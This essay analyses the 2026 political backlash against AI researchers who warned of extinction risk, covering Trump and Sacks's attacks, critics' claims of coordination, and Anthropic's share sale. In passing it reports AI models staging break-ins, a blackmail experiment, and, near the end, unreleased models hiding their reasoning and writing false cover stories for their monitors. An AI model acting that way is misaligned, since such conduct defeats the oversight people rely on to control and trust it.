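However, similar numbers had been public for years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists Hinton's 10 to 20%, Elon Musk's estimate of up to 20% and Amodei's 2025 remark that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that nobody had solved the problem of making powerful AI reliably safe. Within weeks of Sacks's attack, Fortune (2025) described Amodei's warnings of an existential threat. An Anthropic safety researcher who mentioned a 10%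 risk in September 2026 was going no further than the company's chief executive already had.

The biggest change was the size of the audience. Suppose a researcher has told a seminar of 50 people every year since 2023 that she thinks the risk is 10%. In September 2026 she writes the same sentence under Coxon's thread and two million people see it. Newspapers will report that she has come forward, though she is no more candid than before. Coxon had also made a claim about what researchers like her all believed, which gave them an unusual reason to write, because their silence might have looked like a denial.

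Some people were also changing their minds. A few hours before Coxon posted, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Anthropic had changed its explanation of its models' break-ins too. In July it blamed them more on mistakes in its test setup than on the models' goals, but in the week Coxon resigned, after finding a fourth case, it put more weight on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. A researcher who sounded more alarmed in September than in June may have had better reasons to be alarmed.

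The evidence suggests that the safety researchers were more likely free to speak than afraid of the "doomer" label. Hubinger, Marks and Benton worked for a company that had discussed these dangers since 2023, and they spoke within days of having an occasion to. The evidence is weaker for staff elsewhere. Wolfe avoided giving a number, and so few OpenAI employees joined in that it is unclear whether the rest disagreed, were busy or preferred not to take the risk.

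Coxon's accusation was about executives and senior researchers talking to the press, and a wish to "sound sensible" may be strategy as much as fear. An executive may also be protecting a share sale. Amodei is the only executive whose explanation is known. He gave two reasons, the limits of what seemed politically possible and his dislike of the way some pessimists talked, and neither depends on being afraid.

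Dario Amodei later described the industry more harshly, saying that "for too long the industry lied" about AI risks, a remark CBS News used in the headline of *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). If he meant that companies had played down the danger, he was accusing them of something worse than careful phrasing, and the obvious motive would be money.

Private remarks may not show what people really believe either. Lambert thought many people at the labs, especially Anthropic, had lost touch with how others see AI, and that his friends elsewhere agreed they worked with "a religious energy". In an office like that, a person might exaggerate her fear over lunch and give a more considered answer to a journalist. Coxon would have noticed the same difference but concluded that the private version was the sincere one.

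Lambert was more worried about people in the middle who, like him, think AI may well cause disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, without threatening to kill everyone. After September he saw only "a very narrow path" for that view. He expected accelerationists to dismiss every kind of safety work as the mass delusion of "doomers". The political backlash was only beginning, and a Pentagon official had already rejected the extinction warning as a "doom loop".

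## The campaign against "doomerism" in autumn 2026

In the two weeks after 11 September 2026, President Trump, David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump and Pentagon officials, including the one who dismissed a "doom loop", all attacked the warnings that followed Coxon's resignation or the people who gave them. The October 2025 attack had come mainly from Sacks and was about one company's motives. By late September 2026, researchers deciding whether to speak publicly knew that the president had called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax.

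### The president, the Pentagon and the memo

Sacks no longer worked in the White House, but he still advised Trump and co-chaired his science council. In the spring he had helped persuade Trump to weaken a plan for 90-day government reviews of new models, according to Basu's *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (2026). He also co-hosts *All-In*, a podcast on technology, business and politics. Three days after Coxon's thread, he and his co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", an operation to manipulate the public. Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) reports that they linked it to the coming elections and the growing threat from open-source AI. Sacks also suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", according to Hallas's *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026).

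Coxon planned the publicity, since he gave The Wall Street Journal the story before he posted. That doesn't show that anyone else arranged his resignation.

Trump joined in on 14 September with several posts on Truth Social, his social network. He called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy", accused Democrats of stoking the panic, and likened fear of AI to the Russia investigation and his impeachments. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The same day he telephoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage at the *All-In* podcast's conference in Los Angeles. Trump told thousands of investors and executives over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

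Trump also asked why chief executives would want regulation that could cripple their own companies. He and Sacks both thought the warnings were insincere, but his question fits badly with Sacks's charge of regulatory capture, which assumes that Anthropic would gain from regulation.

The Pentagon instead targeted effective altruism. One of its accounts posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described how the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) explained why they were an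 easy target. In a 2024 survey of the movement, 70% of respondents leaned left, and most were young, white, male and highly educated.

Replacing "doomer" with "effective altruist" changes who is at risk. A researcher can try to avoid being called a doomer by sounding calmer, because the word describes a belief. "Effective altruist" describes an association, which softer language won't hide. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% may still have a grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that has ties to the movement and has funded AI safety for years. If this version of the attack has a chilling effect, it may discourage researchers from taking certain money or attending certain conferences, and might not change their public statements.

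A political adviser to Trump who doesn't work for the White House wrote a memo that circulated there in the week of 21 September. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the movement's network. A section on "the Anthropic knot" covers the company's ties to the movement. The adviser also accused effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families", because some of them care about shrimp welfare, and listed abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds" without directly connecting any of these to Amodei.

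Amodei had already lost access in Washington before anyone wrote the memo. Some months earlier, Anthropic staff had asked about a meeting between him and Trump. White House officials advised against it because, a senior official told Curi and Caputo, "Dario's a little too weird" for the president. But the official's explanation covered Amodei's manner and politics as well as his warnings, and by then Anthropic had also fallen out with the Pentagon over its contract.

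### The political groups that used the label

Political groups had been using the word "doomer" for months before Coxon resigned. Some are super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate that spending with a candidate. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* described super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Trump. These groups accused "doomers" of holding back American progress and of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic.

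The newspaper also reported that Sacks had launched his own AI super PAC. Basu is more cautious, saying that Sacks "blessed" an operation that has more than $100 million to advance Trump's AI agenda in the midterm elections and punish candidates who want tougher regulation.

This money threatens politicians more than researchers. A candidate who repeats a safety researcher's warning may face many attack ads. The researcher doesn't face those ads, but fewer politicians may quote her. If so, the public would hear less about extinction even though researchers were still saying the same things.

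In the same spring, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, and "doomers" faced blame as well as ridicule. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Chris Lehane of OpenAI was among the industry figures who blamed their incendiary rhetoric, and that a Substack writer using the suspect's name had discussed Yudkowsky and Soares's book. A researcher might respond by speaking less starkly, either to avoid blame for another attack or out of worry about what an unstable reader might do. The second motive is different from fearing the label or trying to persuade, but it would be hard to tell them apart in a published interview.

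### What the critics get right

Safety groups do coordinate their messaging and spend heavily on it. Over the past decade, wealthy technology donors put hundreds of millions of dollars into nonprofits and grants that pressed universities, companies and governments to take existential risk seriously. More recently, the groups have begun paying for popular videos. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, sponsored an episode of the YouTube series *SciShow* that drew 1.8 million views. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, has funded 30 projects and said it planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required the online creators it supported to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society.

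Some of this material is open to the charge of fear-mongering. Drew Spartz makes YouTube videos about AI safety, and his video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment initially flopped. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a real detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. He chose that detail because it would frighten more people into clicking.

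*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an investigation for the conservative Stanford Review, makes the strongest published case for coordination. Wang found that two nonprofits had helped to organise *Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter from lab employees. They were Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, the group that OpenAI subpoenaed. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, had spoken at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and was later a director of Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from a fund set up by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur convicted of fraud. Amodei hired Hedley in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, when both were thinking about how to prevent an arms race between AI companies.

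Wang also reports on political money from the safety side. Anthropic is the main funder of Public First, a political group that provides most of the money for a super PAC called the Jobs and Democracy PAC. Anthropic is also near the top of the contributor lists of Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, two congressmen who introduced AI bills in the days after the Hugging Face break-in. Those lists combine donations from a company's political committee and its employees, so they don't show how much the company itself decided to give.

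These facts show that the organisers know each other, share donors and were ready to act. Organised movements usually have a mailing list and a draft ready when something newsworthy happens. The facts don't establish Wang's larger claim that the effort was "premeditated", since no activist could have planned the letter around a break-in by OpenAI's own models. They also don't show that the thousand-odd people who signed it were insincere.

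Writers on the left had a different objection. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that talk of existential risk conveniently lets executives avoid the harms their products already cause. She found the timing suspicious, because the warnings came as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. Her argument doesn't depend on whether the executives believe what they say, since even a sincere warning about 2030 can draw attention away from present harms such as a polluted river.

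That depends on whether the total amount of public attention is fixed, and it may not have been in September. If anger about data centres helped Coxon's thread spread, the two worries reinforced each other.

Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry had imposed the story of an AI apocalypse, and that journalists accepted it because they assumed the people building the technology must know best. Ball quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". This is a fair criticism of much of the coverage. Coxon knew how to train language models, but that alone doesn't make him a good judge of how likely humanity is to survive the decade. The criticism applies less to Geoffrey Hinton, who had left the industry, and not at all to the technical arguments, whose validity doesn't depend on who makes them.

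A researcher who warned about extinction that autumn therefore faced accusations from Trump's allies of sabotaging the AI industry and from writers on the left of serving it. Some people inside the safety movement share part of the left's suspicion. Daniel Kokotajlo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many advocates risked being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them. If he is right, some public statements are softened by dependence on the companies rather than by the "doomer" label.

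### Replies from Alexander and Johnston

On 15 October, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, responded to theories that warnings about AI are a corporate plot. He distinguished three such theories, in which companies stress the danger to make their products seem powerful, to distract people from present harms, or to bring about rules only they can meet. He thought all three were plainly false.

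He argued that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. Besides the survey of mostly academic researchers, he pointed to Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computer science's highest prize with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Bengio, who never worked for a big AI company, has said he regretted his life's work. LeCun, who runs an AI company worth about $3 billion, isn't worried.

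Alexander also showed that the companies' leaders gave these warnings before they founded the companies. He linked to a 62-page transcript from October 2013 in which Amodei, who didn't then work in technology, debated strategy with Yudkowsky and other people concerned about AI. In a 2017 podcast, Amodei, then an ordinary employee of OpenAI, was already worried that competing labs would neglect safety in a race. The 2013 debate took place eight years before he co-founded Anthropic, so it is unlikely to have been marketing for the company.

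Finally, he thought such plots would be stupid. Lennard's own article partly supports him, since it mentions that AI shares had fallen during the week of warnings. A company that wanted to raise its valuation would not choose a message that lowered it, although a brief fall in share prices is weak evidence of the longer-term effect.

Alexander's evidence is strong against the idea that companies invented the fear, but weaker against Wang's view, which blames a movement and its donors. Some of the independent experts on Alexander's list, such as Kokotajlo and Paul Christiano, have long worked in the same small circle as the people Wang investigated. So has Alexander, who helped Kokotajlo's group write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario with one ending in which AI wipes out humanity. The survey of academics is the best evidence against Wang's view, because most of them are outside that circle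 and many still took the risk of extinction seriously. A sincere belief can also be useful to a company, so even Alexander's 2013 transcript can't show that Anthropic's lobbying in 2026 was free of self-interest.

Tyler Johnston, in turn, accused the critics of coordination. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that attacked people who warn about AI. He sorted the posts into nine kinds of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. All nine kinds existed before Coxon resigned and spiked immediately afterwards.

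Johnston found that much of the activity came from overlapping accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political allies. He named a16z; two industry-linked political groups, Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action; and Alliance for the Future, which he called a "dark-money" group, meaning its funders aren't public. He said a16z funds some of this political advocacy. Other heavy posters had no known industry ties, and a few were left-wing critics who considered the warnings hype.

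Johnston has a stake in the dispute because he runs The Midas Project, one of the groups OpenAI subpoenaed. He accepted that the safety side also has many well-funded groups, and that any powerful interest deserves suspicion.

Johnston's searches selected accounts for their hostility to AI safety, so they can show which of those accounts were loudest but not how much of the whole backlash the industry produced. The spike after 8 September could also have an innocent explanation, since Coxon's thread reached a huge audience and thousands of people who disagreed with it would have replied that week without any instructions. Johnston's evidence of shared funding and simultaneous posting is the same kind that Wang uses against the safety groups, and has the same weakness.

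### Who went on speaking by name

The campaign is a useful test because being called a doomer became much more damaging on a known date, 14 September. If fear of the label was holding researchers back, those who had spoken out before then should have made milder public statements afterwards or stopped making them.

| Speaker | Before Trump's posts | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Called on the industry to slow down | Promised in November that Anthropic would "pace" training and releases |
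| Sam Altman | Also called for slower development | Said in November that the situation called for more caution |
| Paul Christiano | Expected humanity to lose control of a superintelligence built without better alignment | Put the chance of an AI takeover within a year at about 10% |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Published a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone | Gave away 1,000 copies of it |
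| Timothy Gowers | Had mostly worried about climate change | Wrote about the risk of extinction and advised a new safety institute |

Headlines had called Christiano a "doomer" in 2024. On 16 November, two months after joining OpenAI's board, he gave a long interview as a private citizen. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises his view that, unless development slows, there is a one in three chance that an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He also thought no single existing method had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

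He wanted the labs to stop improving their algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. If China stole them during a rapid advance, he argued, American labs could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. "I think they should stop that right now," he said of the work on algorithms, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. OpenAI does this work, so he was asking the company whose board he sits on, among others, to stop. If a takeover requires an AI of the kind he described, his two figures imply a roughly 30% chance that such a system would take over.

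Two days after Trump's posts, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's LessWrong name) and Sabien (2026) marked the first anniversary of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They celebrated "still being alive and fighting" and offered free copies. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, was also undeterred, though the evidence for this period is weaker. Alexander reported in October that Kokotajlo put the chance of AI killing everyone at about 80%, but this is Alexander's account, not a new statement by Kokotajlo.

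New people were still joining AI safety efforts, including Timothy Gowers, a British mathematician and Fields Medalist. Jacob Tsimerman, who had won the Fields Medal that summer, gave up mathematical research to work on AI safety and founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. He invited Gowers to join its scientific panel. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explained on 16 October that he had agreed because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He also argued that if mathematicians lowered the probability of extinction by only 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, or 0.1% of everyone alive. Gowers had little to fear from the White House, and his uncertainty made it hard to call him a fanatic.

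None of these people became noticeably milder, but they are also the people best protected from an insult. Amodei's stake in Anthropic is worth more than $20 billion, Christiano sits on a company's board, and Yudkowsky's reputation rests on being alarming. Such a list would miss a PhD student who decided in October not to post about extinction. A better test would compare how many lab employees mentioned extinction by name in the week before 14 September and in the months after it, but the number would probably have fallen anyway as Coxon's thread dropped out of the news.

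The campaign may also have failed to make the belief embarrassing. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, so researchers who warned about extinction that autumn were addressing a public that mostly took the possibility seriously. Forlini also thought that hostility to AI had grown since the attacks began. Coxon's thread and the extensive coverage of it are a more likely cause of that growth than the memes.

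### Anthropic, effective altruism and the share sale

Anthropic's leaders keep their distance from effective altruism, but they began doing so before the memo. "I don't identify with that terminology," Daniela Amodei told Wired in a story published in March 2025, about seven months before Sacks accused the company of fear-mongering and eighteen months before the memo. Amanda Askell, an early employee who helps to develop the principles for Claude's behaviour, told the magazine that the movement was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has also insisted in interviews that he isn't a member.

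The Amodeis had another reason to avoid the effective altruist name. Bankman-Fried was the movement's best-known supporter until his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022, and FTX had been a major investor in Anthropic. Scribner notes that Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction damaged the movement's reputation. Critics find the distancing unconvincing because many of Anthropic's early staff and funders had ties to the movement. Still, a company can hire many effective altruists without its founders being effective altruists themselves. Dropping the name didn't make the Amodeis quieter about AI, since Dario published his long essay on its dangers ten months after the Wired story.

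Anthropic's share sale more plausibly limited what the company said that autumn. American law restricts publicity by a company preparing to sell shares to the public. During this "quiet period", the company and its representatives may not stir up interest in the shares, although they may still publish the kind of factual information they normally publish. A company that breaks the rules may have to postpone the sale or offer to buy shares back. In 2004 Playboy published an interview with Google's founders just before that company's sale, and Google dealt with the problem by adding the interview to its prospectus, the formal document describing the shares.

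Anthropic had filed its first paperwork by June 2026, and Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier in September. If frightening talk about AI were really advertising, as some critics believe, a cautious lawyer would have wanted him to stay quiet. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks wrote about extinction in the same period, so the rules evidently didn't stop senior safety staff either. Anthropic may have given other employees stricter instructions, which it would have no reason to publish.

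The law also requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, so in this respect the sale made Anthropic say more. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes a warning in the prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks". This is weaker evidence of candour than Amodei's essays, because companies list every danger they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits. But if Anthropic were afraid of the president, a document that regulators and investors will scrutinise would be an odd place to repeat a warning he has called a hoax.

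When trading began on 19 November, Amodei said that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he added. The share sale had raised a record $81.3 billion from investors who expected growth. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches law at Harvard, told NPR that if safety decisions hurt the company's profits, its share price will react and investors will have reason to press for different decisions.

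### What lab employees would say only anonymously

Five days after the listing, Axios published a bleaker account, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). It was based on conversations with more than two dozen anonymous people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and that these models were difficult or impossible to contain in tests. The most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the humans monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

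One researcher worried that models smarter than the people supervising them "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and said many existing safety methods would then stop working. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared the executives would choose profits over safety.

The public statements in the same article are calmer. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the hardest safety work was still to come and that the company might slow down even at a cost. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay releases. Hubinger, whom Mills identifies only as Anthropic's alignment lead, wrote on X in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Because that post predates November, it can't show how freely he felt able to speak then.

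Like the silence of OpenAI's former staff, the employees' anonymity suggests fear of the employer more than fear of the label, although it resembles the gap between private belief and public statement that a chilling effect requires. The employees were revealing how unreleased products behaved in tests, which companies normally treat as a trade secret, and accusing their own bosses of bad judgement. Either could cost someone a job. They were not hiding a belief in extinction, which their colleagues had already expressed by name. Anthropic's staff had a further reason for discretion, because their shares had just begun trading and most could sell no more than a tenth of their holdings on the first day.

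Anonymity is also routine in this kind of reporting. The official who called Amodei weird and a Democratic donor who told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" both spoke anonymously. Their anonymity does not show that critics of AI safety are afraid to speak.

The most direct sign that the campaign worried researchers comes from Basu, who reported a growing fear inside the labs that warnings about catastrophe would become "coded as anti-Trump politics". Critch and Krueger had worried about this in 2020. A researcher with that fear might wait until after the midterm elections to speak, or talk to Republicans about hacking instead of extinction, though Basu gives no example of anyone who did either. The fear is also that half the country will stop listening, which researchers can worry about without being afraid for themselves.
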